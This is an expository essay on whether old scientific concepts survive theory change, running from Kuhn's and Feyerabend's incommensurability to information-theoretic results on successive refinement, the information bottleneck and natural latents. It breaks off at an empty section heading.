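Applying relativity only to slow bodies yields equations that look exactly like Newton's. Thomas Kuhn denied in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that this recovers Newton's theory, and *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) quotes the passage in which he calls the derivation "spurious". The letters in the equations still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass, and Kuhn thought that Newton had used the same words for different things. Newton's mass is conserved, for example, while Einstein's can turn into energy. If Kuhn was right, equations can survive a change of theory even when the concepts in them are replaced.

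Paul Feyerabend published a similar argument in the same year, and he and Kuhn both called such theories *incommensurable*, a term from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. We can still compare them, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. Kuhn likewise insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*.

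### Feyerabend on mass, time and temperature

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend attacked Nagel's assumption that a term keeps its meaning when one theory reduces to another. He called two concepts incommensurable if one could not be defined in the other theory's vocabulary or connected to the other by a true empirical statement.

Feyerabend's examples included mass, length and duration. Mass in Newton's physics is a property of the body alone, but in relativity, he wrote, it is a relation between the body and a coordinate system, so a statement of the mass is incomplete until we name the system. Measurements of classical and relativistic mass agree for slow bodies, but he denied that they measure the same thing. He added that we could define the exact classical concepts in relativistic terms only by assuming, falsely, that light travels infinitely fast.

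The example of mass is weaker than it looks, because relativity also has a *rest mass*, which is the same in every coordinate system. Feyerabend's contrast applies only to *relativistic mass*, which is rest mass multiplied by the Lorentz factor and so increases with speed. Time supports his argument better. In Newton's theory, two distant explosions either happen at the same moment or they don't. In relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about this, and the theory gives no basis for saying that only one of them is right.

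Feyerabend also discussed temperature. Thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures by the heat that a reversible engine takes in at one and gives out at the other. He argued that this definition, if it holds for every material, implies the second law of thermodynamics without exceptions. But the molecular theory allows rare exceptions, so nothing in it has exactly the properties of the older temperature. The difference is minute, since the energy of a body of 10²² molecules typically fluctuates by about one part in a hundred billion.

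### Kuhn's planets

Kuhn's first version of incommensurability covered changes in which problems scientists thought worth solving, in the meanings of their words, and even in what they saw when they looked at the same thing. Over the following decades he narrowed it to *taxonomic incommensurability*, in which two theories sort the same objects into kinds that cut across each other.

His standard example is the word "planet". Ptolemy, whose astronomy put the Earth at the centre, counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Copernicus and his successors counted the Earth as a planet but not the Sun.

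| Body | Planet for Ptolemy? | Planet for Copernicans? |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | yes | yes |
| Sun, Moon | yes | no |
| Earth | no | yes |

If someone picks one of these eight bodies at random, our initial uncertainty about whether Ptolemy counted it as a planet is 0.54 bits. If we learn that Copernicans don't call it a planet, it must be the Sun or the Moon, both of which Ptolemy counted. If they do call it a planet, there is a one in six chance that it is the Earth, which Ptolemy excluded. The average remaining uncertainty, H(old | new), is 0.49 bits, so the new label removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty about the old one.

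The rest of Copernican astronomy removes all of it. An astronomer can calculate from the positions of the bodies how each one looks from the Earth. Ptolemy's planets are the ones that wander against the fixed stars ("planet" comes from a Greek word for wanderer). The new theory therefore determines which bodies belong to the old category and explains why the category was useful to people who watched the sky from the Earth, although the new word "planet" does neither.

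Kuhn would have replied that listing the bodies an old term referred to does not recover the old concept. On his *no-overlap principle*, two terms for kinds may share members only if one kind includes the other, as animals include dogs. Ptolemy's planets and the Copernicans' share five members, but neither group includes the other. Kuhn thought that astronomers couldn't just add the old term to the new vocabulary, because scientists attach laws to kinds. Ptolemy's planets circle the Earth and Copernican planets circle the Sun, so anyone who used both terms with these laws attached would have conflicting expectations about Mars. A Ptolemaic astronomer also couldn't make sense of "planets orbit the Sun", since the Sun was a planet in Ptolemy's system.

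This rules out a single theory in which both are kinds with their own laws. A Copernican can still use "wanderer" as a description with no laws attached, much as botanists can talk about weeds.

### From meaning to deduction

Feyerabend called his argument "simple and clear". With its conclusion about reduction added, it has four steps:

1. The meaning of a scientific term depends on the theory in which people use it.
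2. A new theory contradicts some of the old principles that gave the old terms their meaning.
3. A word that appears in both theories therefore means something different in each.
4. Neither theory then follows from the other, even if their equations look the same.

Feyerabend thought that the meaning of even everyday words depends on theory. People once objected that if the Earth were round, anyone on the far side would fall off. They were using "down" for a single direction throughout space. Newton's space has no such direction, so someone who accepts his physics has to understand "down" as meaning towards some centre, such as the Earth's.

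The example is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of a theory contributes to a word's meaning. If the whole theory did, the slightest correction would change the meaning of every term, and two scientists who disagreed about mass would merely be talking about different things. Dudley Shapere asked whether incommensurable theories could even be rivals. In 1965 Feyerabend proposed that meaning changes only if the new theory implies that nothing falls under the old concepts, or if it changes the system of classes itself. On this view, discovering a stronger rubber band doesn't give us a new concept of a rubber band. Norton finds this reasonable but doubts that Feyerabend was entitled to it, given his own view that terms get their meanings from the theory as a whole.

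An old theory and its successor usually conflict, as they did over falling bodies and the second law. But a conflict changes a word's meaning only if the meaning depended on the disputed principle. Kuhn held that when people called Copernicus mad for saying that the Earth moved, part of what they meant by "earth" was a fixed position. It seems more natural to say that they meant the thing under their feet and were wrong about whether it moved.

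Philosophers distinguish a term's *sense*, roughly the way it presents something, from its *reference*, the thing it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. In 1967, Israel Scheffler used this distinction to argue against Kuhn and Feyerabend that two theories can contradict each other as long as their terms refer to the same things, even if the senses differ. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, finds this objection only partly successful because reference sometimes changes too. "Planet" is a likely example. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* notes that later philosophers extended Scheffler's reply to terms whose references only overlap.

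In 1961, Nagel partly accepted that a difference in meaning blocks deduction. If physicists redefine "temperature" as average molecular energy, he wrote, what they derive only looks like the gas law. To derive the real law, they need a bridge law that connects temperature in the old sense to molecular energy. Feyerabend answered that any such bridge law is false, because nothing in nature has exactly the old kind of temperature.

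In the 1970s Nagel, who by then allowed approximations in a reduction, replied that a term may depend on some theory without depending on either of the two theories being compared. For instance, people can use a thermometer without relying on any theory about what heat is made of. In 1961 he had already written that an experimental law has "a life of its own" and can outlast any theory that explains it.

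Feyerabend was right that the old theory, exactly as its users understood it, doesn't follow from the new one. But Schaffner's model of reduction is compatible with this, because it requires deriving only a corrected version of the old theory. The dispute is then about whether the corrected version refers to the same things as the original.

### How a word keeps its reference

According to the *causal theory of reference*, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a word gets its reference when someone introduces it in the presence of a thing, and later speakers inherit that reference from earlier ones. A description doesn't determine what the word refers to, so people who believed water was an element could still refer to H₂O, because that was the stuff in front of them. If scientific terms work this way, they can keep their reference when theories change.

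But pointing is often ambiguous. Someone who points at a cat and introduces a word might mean cats, furry things or living things, and Norton observes that no amount of pointing at a hot oven picks out its temperature. The causal theory can also make reference too easy. Rivat (2025) notes in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* that if a word refers to whatever causes some phenomenon, it will nearly always refer to something, however mistaken the scientific theory that uses it. Many philosophers therefore combine a causal link with some description. In Rivat's version, a term refers if we can specify the thing it is meant to pick out within the range where the scientific theory makes accurate predictions. "Gravity", as a relation between distant masses, meets this condition near the Earth, even though general relativity describes gravity as curved spacetime.

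Whether "planet" kept its reference depends on the description early astronomers attached to it. If they meant "whatever kind of thing Mars and Jupiter are", they were already referring to our planets, and were wrong to include the Sun and leave out the Earth. In that case the new term recovers the old one perfectly. If they meant "whatever wanders among the stars", they were right about the Sun, and the word later changed its reference. The 0.49 bits measure how well the new label recovers the way people *applied* the old one, which may differ from what they were trying to refer to. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* concludes that the reference of such terms can change, but that those who claim it does have not conclusively shown it.

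### What Newton's "mass" referred to

Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there may be no fact about which of two things an old term referred to. Relativity distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of about 1.15 kg at half the speed of light. Newton believed mass is the same for all observers, which is true of rest mass. He also believed momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. Field saw nothing in Newton's usage that favoured one over the other. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, "mass" *partially referred* to both.

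Field could still say that many of Newton's statements were true. A statement is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both; otherwise it is neither. "A body with more mass needs more force to give it the same acceleration" is true on both. "Mass is the same for all observers" and "momentum is mass times velocity" are each neither true nor false. But joining these two with "and" produces a false statement, because each reading makes one half false.

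John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass. In relativity, momentum is rest mass times a version of velocity that uses the time on a clock travelling with the body, so Field's main reason for considering relativistic mass disappears. Physicists' later usage also fits their view. Vargas (2022), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, observes that physics seems to have been replacing relativistic mass with rest mass, which is closer to Newton's concept. But later usage can't by itself show what Newton meant, and rest mass doesn't have every property he expected. For example, a helium atom has about 0.7 per cent less rest mass than the four hydrogen atoms that fuse to form it.

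According to Norton, whether such errors change what a word refers to depends on how many other candidates are nearby. If every coin in a bag weighs about 5 grams and together they weigh 51 grams, we conclude there are ten, because a bag can't hold 10.2 coins. Norton thinks "mass" and "temperature" can likewise keep their reference despite errors if there is nothing else close by for them to refer to. He expects realists to think such candidates are sparse and antirealists to think they are dense, so he sees little prospect of agreement. But Field's example is difficult even for a realist, because relativity supplies two candidates that are almost equal for slow bodies.

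Whether Field is right about Newton's term "mass" matters less for recoverability, because we can calculate a body's relativistic mass from its rest mass and speed. If he is right, Newton's term was ambiguous between these two quantities, so relativity has added a distinction without losing one.

### Learning a language without translating it

Donald Davidson thought the idea of an untranslatable theory barely coherent, since Kuhn himself described the old theories well in modern English. Sankey replies that translation fails for only part of a theory's vocabulary, and that a person can understand something without being able to translate it.

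In a 1984 talk, published in 2014 as *Rhetoric and Liberation*, Kuhn said he had only ever meant that small groups of interrelated terms resist translation, not whole languages, and that an outsider can learn a language that doesn't translate into their own. This partly reversed his earlier view. As Wray (2024) recounts in *Kuhn on Translation*, Kuhn had once suggested that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution should become translators. He later said that they had to become bilingual instead and keep the two vocabularies separate.

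As a graduate student in the 1940s, Kuhn found parts of Aristotle's physics absurd until he realised that the word usually translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. Modern English has no single word for this broader concept, but readers can learn it from a paragraph of explanation and some practice with the texts. McDowell (2025) reads Kuhn as holding that the practice matters more than any definition, because we understand an old vocabulary by recognising the problems it was developed to solve.

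Feyerabend also allowed incommensurable concepts to coexist, with people using them on different occasions. A physicist can talk about the temperature of the milk without thinking about molecules, then calculate their average energy in the laboratory. He prohibited only using both concepts in the same argument, where their conflicting principles could lead to a contradiction.

A more capable observer could therefore learn an old taxonomy even if none of the observer's own terms matched the old ones. It would need examples of how people used the old words, and enough memory to keep both systems. Planetarium software can base all its calculations on orbits around the Sun and still label the seven wandering bodies that Ptolemy called planets. It would use his category only to describe his astronomy, not to predict where Mars will be tomorrow, so a search of only its orbital calculations would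 not find Ptolemy's "planet".

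## Mathematical results for one observer whose capacity grows

Planetarium software can store Ptolemy's category of planets alongside its own categories, but an observer with little memory has to choose the most useful summary that fits. For simple observers, we can determine exactly whether the best summary at a larger capacity contains the best one at a smaller capacity, and sometimes it does not.

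### Cutting an interval into cells

Suppose a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The observer cuts this range into cells, remembers only which cell x fell in, and later guesses the middle of that cell. Engineers call this a *quantiser*. We can score it by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between x and the guess. Within a cell of width w, this error is w²/12.

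With two cells, the best cut is at 1/2 and the error is 1/48. With three, the best cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3 and the error falls to 1/108, but the cut at 1/2 is gone. A third of the time x lies in the middle cell, where it is equally likely to be on either side of 1/2, so H(old | new) is 1/3 of a bit.

The observer could keep the cut at 1/2 and add another at 1/4. Its cells would then have widths of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the error would be 5/384, about 41 per cent more than with the best three cells. With four cells, the observer can keep the cut at 1/2 and still minimise the error, because the best cuts are at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. However, moving from the best three cells to the best four means dropping the cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, and knowing the four-cell label leaves about 0.46 bits of uncertainty about the three-cell label.

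| Cells | Lowest error | Bits left open about the two-cell label | Extra error from keeping the cut at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/48 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 1/108 | 1/3 | 41% |
| 4 | 1/192 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 1/300 | 1/5 | 13% |
| 101 | 1/122,412 | 1/101 | 0.03% |

The best scheme with k cells contains the best scheme with m cells only if k is a multiple of m. The cut at 1/2 therefore appears only when the number of cells is even. But the loss shrinks as the cells get narrower, so in this example the incentive to give up an old concept is greatest when capacity is small.

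An observer that expected its capacity to grow could make its first cut at about 0.41 and later divide the larger part in two. Its error would be about 9 per cent above the minimum at both stages, instead of at the minimum first and 41 per cent above it later.

In *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering*, Arutyunova and Röglin (2022) studied the same trade-off for algorithms that sort data points into groups. A *hierarchical* clustering merges groups step by step, so every finer grouping refines every coarser one. They calculated how much worse this restriction can make a clustering than the best one with the same number of groups. In the worst case, the more restricted clustering's largest radius is exactly 4 times as large, or its largest diameter is 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83) times as large, depending on which is being minimized. The gap may be much smaller for ordinary data.

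A more accurate summary can be worse for a particular purpose. An observer with the two-cell scheme can always say whether x is above 1/2, but with the three-cell scheme it is right only five times in six. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) explains that a summary with less information can do better only if the richer summary fails to refine it. If an observer only splits its existing categories, it can ignore the new distinctions, so its best achievable payoff can't fall, leaving aside any penalty for using more memory.

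### Successive refinement

Claude Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* gives the least memory that a summary needs for a given accuracy. A *source* produces symbols one after another, independently and with fixed probabilities. An encoder describes a long block of them using R bits per symbol, the *rate*, and D, the *distortion*, is the average error per symbol when someone reconstructs the block. The *mutual information* I(X; X̂) is the number of bits by which the reconstruction X̂ reduces our uncertainty about the symbol X. For long blocks, the lowest possible rate is

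R(D) = min I(X; X̂),

where the minimum is over all ways of producing X̂ from X with an average error of at most D.

Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, asked when an encoder can work in two stages without waste. It first stores a coarse description at the lowest rate for error D₁, then adds just enough bits to reach the lowest rate for a smaller error D₂. The source is *successively refinable* if the combined description always achieves D₂. They proved that a two-stage description achieves this exactly when there are an optimal coarse reconstruction X̂₁ and an optimal fine one X̂₂ that form a *Markov chain*:

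X → X̂₂ → X̂₁.

This means that once we know X̂₂, X̂₁ gives no further information about X. Someone with only the fine description X̂₂ could degrade it, for example by adding noise, to produce a coarse description statistically equivalent to X̂₁.

To see why the condition is necessary, we can split up the information in both descriptions together:

I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) = I(X; X̂₂) + I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂).

The first term on the right is the information required for the fine description alone. The second is the extra information required to keep whatever the coarse description contains and the fine one lacks, and it is zero only for a Markov chain. If the old label is a function of the state of the world, as it is for the quantiser, the second term equals H(old | new).

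A Gaussian source, whose values follow a bell curve, is successively refinable under squared error. Achieving a mean squared error of D requires at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits per symbol, where σ² is the source's variance, so each additional bit can reduce the error to a quarter of its previous value. With a variance of 1, one bit gives an error of 1/4 and two bits give 1/16. The best one-bit reconstruction has a variance of 3/4. Adding independent Gaussian detail with variance 3/16 gives the two-bit reconstruction, and adding more with variance 1/16 gives the source itself. An observer can therefore store one bit per symbol now and another later, and reach the same error as if it had planned for two from the start.

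### Why long blocks help

The Gaussian result holds only in the limit of long blocks. For a single Gaussian number with variance 1, the best two-cell scheme cuts at 0. The best four-cell scheme refines it by adding cuts at about ±0.98. But Equitz and Cover point out that the best eight-cell scheme doesn't refine the four-cell one. Its cuts nearest to ±0.98 are at about ±1.05, so knowing a number's eight-cell label leaves roughly 0.15 bits of uncertainty about its four-cell label.

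In the uniform example, an observer that encodes one number at a time can't go from two cells to three by dividing both halves equally, because each half would need one and a half pieces. If it keeps the cut at 1/2, it must divide one half in two and leave the other whole. A block of n numbers has 2ⁿ combinations of halves, and an encoder can divide each combination into about 1.5ⁿ pieces. For large n, rounding 1.5ⁿ to a whole number makes almost no difference.

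The encoder then uses the same memory per number as three cells and still records which half each number is in. A Gaussian source is the hardest to compress of all sources with the same variance, and the Gaussian formula gives 1/108 here, so the encoder's error approaches 1/108 or less and the 41 per cent penalty disappears. An encoder that didn't record the halves might do even better with long blocks, so this doesn't prove that the uniform source is successively refinable. The method also helps only an observer that can store many cases together.

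### A source that fails

Even long blocks don't always suffice, as Equitz and Cover showed with a counterexample based on a problem by A. M. Gerrish. The source produces 1, 2 or 3, where 2 has probability p and the other two symbols are equally likely. The error is the absolute difference between the symbol and its reconstruction. Refinement fails if p is less than 3 − 2√2, about 0.17.

When p = 0.1 and the average error is about 0.82, the best description uses "2" about 30 per cent of the time. The chance that the symbol is 2 is 11.7 per cent when the description uses "2" and 9.3 per cent otherwise. At an average error of about 0.40, the best description uses only "1" and "3", and the chance of a 2 is 10 per cent in both cases. This more accurate description contains no information about whether the symbol is 2, so degrading it cannot recover the weak evidence in the coarser description.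 At still smaller errors the label "2" returns, much as the cut at 1/2 does with four cells.

The possible loss is tiny, because the coarse description uses only about 0.03 bits per symbol. Lastras and Berger (2001) proved in *All sources are nearly successively refinable* that, under squared error, an encoder for any source can stay within half a bit per symbol of the lowest possible rate at every stage. For a Gaussian source, an extra half bit per symbol halves the squared error. A half-bit gap therefore matters to an observer with one bit per symbol but is negligible for one with twenty.

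These encoders plan their stages in advance. Cohen, Draper and colleagues (2003) studied shortening an existing description that wasn't designed to be shortened. For squared error and finely detailed descriptions, they found that the lack of planning requires at most another half bit, or at most doubles the error.

### Summaries for prediction

Rate-distortion theory requires us to say how bad each error is. The *information bottleneck* instead specifies what the observer wants to predict. If X is what it observes and Y is what it cares about, such as today's weather map and tomorrow's rain, it looks for a summary T of X that maximises

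I(Y; T), subject to I(X; T) ≤ λ,

where λ is its capacity. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, kept X and Y fixed, increased λ, and asked whether the new best summary could contain the old one. Their informal example of failure is teaching, where advanced students sometimes have to unlearn an approximation that was the best thing to teach beginners.

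They showed that refinement always holds if X and Y are jointly Gaussian, if each has only two values, or if X completely determines Y. They considered the last case less interesting than it sounds, because the solution they used is just a version of Y that gets less noisy as capacity grows.

For other cases they found a geometrical test. Suppose X has three possible states. Each label of T gives a probability for each state, and we can plot the three probabilities as a point in a triangle. Degrading a summary mixes its labels, so each new point must lie between the old ones. Under a mild technical condition, the finer summary refines the coarser one exactly when all the coarse points lie within the shape that the fine points span. Gerrish's source fails this test because its two fine points span a line along which the probability of a 2 is always 10 per cent, and the coarse points lie off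 that line.

Charvin and colleagues then generated three-state problems at random. Refinement usually failed while the best summary had only two labels, because its two points moved along curved paths as capacity grew and the line between them missed their earlier positions. Once capacity was large enough for a third label, the three points formed a triangle, which often contained the earlier points.

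They measured the losses by estimating how much information about X the coarse summary held that the fine one lacked. The peak loss was typically about 1 per cent of the information in the two summaries together, and never more than 5.4 per cent. That is encouraging, but the largest problems had only 20 states and 10 outcomes, and it is unclear whether the result extends to systems like trained networks.

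By a theorem associated with David Blackwell, a new summary that refines the old one allows decisions at least as good for *every* task that depends on X, including tasks unrelated to Y. If the new summary does not refine the old one, there is some task for which the observer would have done better with the old one.

*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) describes how the summary grows in the Gaussian case. The observer first devotes all its capacity to the most informative component of X. It starts on a second component only when adding capacity to the first would yield no more information than adding it to the second. As capacity grows, the summary therefore gains new components at distinct thresholds and keeps the old ones.

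### Learning broad distinctions first

A similar order appears in a model of learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, wanted to explain why children often learn broad categories before narrow ones. Their network receives an item x, such as a canary, and predicts its properties through two layers of weights:

ŷ = W²W¹x.

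The network is *linear*, since each layer only computes weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each example to reduce the squared error. The outcome of training depends on the *singular value decomposition* of the correlations between items and properties, which separates these correlations into independent patterns. The *singular value* s of each pattern measures its strength.

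One version of their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. Apart from a common scale factor, the pattern that all four share has strength √7 (about 2.65), the contrast between animals and plants has strength √3 (about 1.73), and the contrast within each pair has strength 1.

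If a is how much of a pattern the network has learned so far, and τ sets the speed of learning, the two-layer network follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

A pattern grows slowly while a is small, because a multiplies the growth rate. If a starts at a small value ε, the network takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to learn the pattern. With ε = 0.001, this is 3.0τ for what all four items share, 4.3τ for animals versus plants, and 6.9τ for canary versus salmon. In a network with a single layer of weights, the growth rate lacks the factor a, and the time is about τ ln(s/ε). The same three patterns then take 7.9τ, 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so this network does not learn broad distinctions earlier than narrow ones.

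Between stages, the network makes errors that are not in its data. When it has learned what animals share but not yet how they differ, it predicts a value of about 0.5 for "can fly" for both the canary and the salmon. As it learns to distinguish them, the canary's value rises to 1 and the salmon's falls to 0.

This is refinement, because the new contrast leaves the earlier ones in place. An item's position on the animal-plant axis can still be read after the canary and the salmon separate. More generally, the best linear summary with k + 1 dimensions contains the best one with k, as long as the singular values differ. An independent dimension can be added without changing the others, unlike a new quantiser cell, which has to take part of the interval from existing cells. Even a distinction that cuts across the hierarchy, such as male and female, can be added this way, because the network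 can represent it on its own axis.

Saxe and colleagues derive the broad-to-narrow order by assuming small initial weights, gradual learning, nearly uncorrelated inputs and data in which broader distinctions are stronger. If members of different middle-level categories differ enough from one another, the middle level has the largest singular values and the network learns it first.

The size of a network's initial weights and the balance between its layers also affect whether it forms new internal features or fits the data while barely changing those it has. *Get rich quick* (2024) and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) show this by solving related models exactly. Saxe and colleagues found that networks with large initial weights could learn identical predictions but represent different items as similar.

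### When the goal, the source or the evidence changes

All these guarantees assume that the observer keeps facing the same source, judges success in the same way and gets no new kind of observation. The error measure alone can decide whether a source is successively refinable. Gerrish's source isn't under absolute error, but Equitz and Cover proved that every source with finitely many symbols is successively refinable when all mistakes count equally. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) shows that the same holds when the observer reports probabilities and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct symbol.

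A change of goal can remove an old concept. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) considers a source with two independent parts, such as the colour and shape of randomly painted blocks. If the first summary is for predicting colour and the second for predicting shape, the best second summary contains nothing about colour. Keeping the colour would use capacity without helping the observer predict shape.

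But people can also choose to reward the old concept at the first stage and something else later. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (2026) treats a caption as the coarse description of an image and the pixels as the fine one. The standard coding theorem still gives the achievable rates, because its proof doesn't assume that both stages use the same error measure. The theorem can therefore be used to calculate how much coding efficiency, if any, is lost by building a detailed image code on top of human words.

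The source may change as well. In Saxe and colleagues' model, a network learns a category only if the category is large enough to stand out from background noise. At one noise level, it can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 features in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features. If the numbers of items and features in the world both double but the category stays the same, a network trained from scratch on the larger world would miss the category.

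New observations can make earlier memories redundant. *On Multistage Successive Refinement for Wyner-Ziv Source Coding with Degraded Side Informations* studies observers that receive better additional information at later stages. Even the Gaussian source, which is successively refinable without additional information, is not successively refinable in the strict sense here, because some of the bits an observer stored when it had a poor instrument duplicate what a better instrument later shows.

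## Mathematical results for two observers with different models

Two separate observers may make the same predictions with different concepts. Suppose two neighbouring weather stations each report rain on half of all days, and their reports agree nine days out of ten. Alice treats the first station's report as the true weather and the second as a copy that is wrong one day in ten. Bob does the reverse. They assign the same probability to every pair of reports. But knowing only what Bob takes the weather to be leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1 bit, about what Alice takes it to be.

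"The true weather" is a *latent variable* in both models, a quantity not directly observed that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

### The translatability theorem

Their answer uses three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob divide some of their data into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and give every combination of values the same probability. They may disagree about other data.
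- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. The latent therefore accounts for all the dependence between the parts.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

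The "if" part has a short proof when the conditions hold exactly. Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's. By redundancy, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two equal quantities can be independent only if neither varies, so A is constant for each value of B, which means that B determines A.

This argument does not require Alice's latent to mediate. Recovery requires only that the old concept be redundant and that the new model mediate. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

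The "only if" part holds because Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from it, and the same applies to X₂. A guarantee that covers every choice must cover these two, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The weather station example fails for this reason, since Alice used X₁ and Bob used X₂. No other latent would have worked for Alice, because all four pairs of reports can occur. This means only a constant is a function of each station's report, and a constant can't explain why the stations usually agree. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent given some value that each part determines exactly.

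Real cases are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version:

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here ε_med is the dependence, in bits, that remains between the two parts once B is known, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about A that remains after seeing either part alone. For the weather stations, the bound is about 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing for a concept that holds only 1 bit.

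### Temperature and coin flips

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Suppose a known amount of gas is at equilibrium in a fixed container, and X₁ and X₂ are the detailed molecular states of two small regions some distance apart. Each state determines the temperature very precisely, to within a few parts in a billion for a cubic millimetre of air, which contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. Molecular chaos destroys nearly all other connections between the regions, so they are almost independent given the temperature. Any model that explains why the regions resemble each other must therefore contain something that determines the temperature to nearly that precision. If someone heats one end of the container, the regions no longer share a temperature and the argument fails.

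Natural latents can also link a system's states at different times. If a system scrambles everything except one conserved quantity, its early and late states both determine that quantity and are otherwise almost independent.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for the coin of unknown bias described earlier. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (heads or tails), then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch is usually enough to infer the first batch's median, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Nearly all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero. This lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, compared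 with an actual uncertainty of about 0.04 bits.

The median is redundant but not a natural latent, because the batches remain dependent given the median. A coin that lands heads 900 times in one batch will probably land heads about 900 times in the next, and the median doesn't record the number of heads. The median is still recoverable, as the proof allows.

Finer concepts are harder to guarantee. If Carol sorts the number of heads into ten equal ranges, the second batch leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's range. If she uses the exact number of heads, it leaves about 6 of the original 10 bits. Larger batches reduce these errors. Dividing the data into more parts makes the proven bound worse, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend comparing two batches of 500 for 1,000 rolls of a biased die, rather than treating each roll separately.

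### Can scientists make concepts that will last?

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts are likely to carry over into future theories. If Alice is today's scientist and Bob is a later one with a better theory, the guarantee depends on whether the theorem's conditions still hold for the two of them.

Agreement on observables is the condition most likely to fail, because a better theory usually makes some different predictions. If those predictions concern other data, the guarantee is unaffected. But suppose Alice had believed that the two weather stations always agree. In her model, "rain" would be a perfect natural latent. Bob knows that they disagree one day in ten, so he can use a latent that leaves almost half a bit of uncertainty about her concept. Alice could not have detected this from her own calculation, because it used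 her mistaken probabilities.

The proof requires that Alice's concept is still redundant according to Bob's predictions and that his latent mediates, but the two don't need to agree on every probability. A better check is therefore for Alice to work out the concept separately from each part of the data and see whether the answers match, which would be some evidence of redundancy.

For Newton's universal time, such a check would have guaranteed the rough concept but left open whether the exact one would survive. Under relativity, as we saw, a clock moving past at 30 km/s drifts from one on the ground by only a fraction of a second a year. If both clocks are accurate only to a second a day, their owners will find that they agree within that error. Rough elapsed time is therefore redundant, and any later theory that explains why the clocks agree has to determine it. Exact universal time is not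 redundant, but nobody could have discovered this with such poor clocks.

The approximate version of the theorem helps only a little here, because its error terms cover mediation and redundancy but not disagreement about the observables. A lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix partly fills this gap by showing that if one set of predictions satisfies a condition exactly and a second set is close to the first, the second nearly satisfies it too. They measure closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits it takes to encode data using the wrong probabilities. But the divergence becomes infinite if Alice rules out something Bob thinks possible, as she did when she assumed the stations never disagree.

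The errors are also averages over the cases that currently occur. As in the lopsided four-state world, a small error may come from rare exceptions that later become common.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the data in the same way, and Bob's greater skill doesn't ensure this. Suppose they have two photographs of the same bicycle against unrelated backgrounds. Alice treats each photograph as one part, so the bicycle's colour is redundant. Bob puts both images of the bicycle in one part and both backgrounds in the other. His two parts have nothing in common, so a constant mediates between them, and the theorem no longer guarantees that his latent determines the colour.

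Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) raised this dependence on the choice of variables in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's earlier work. Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division into variables, because things mostly affect what is near them in space and time. One of the reviewers was doubtful. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to that centre, and these variables mix information from everywhere in the group. Wentworth's reply is more persuasive for temperature than for a concept like debt, which has no obvious location.

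Mediation, by contrast, should get easier to satisfy as Bob gets stronger. If he keeps everything in X₁ that could help him predict X₂, what he keeps will mediate between X₁ and X₂. But he could also satisfy mediation by memorising all of X₁. The theorem would then hold only because Alice's concept was already a function of the raw data.

### Why a function may be useless in practice

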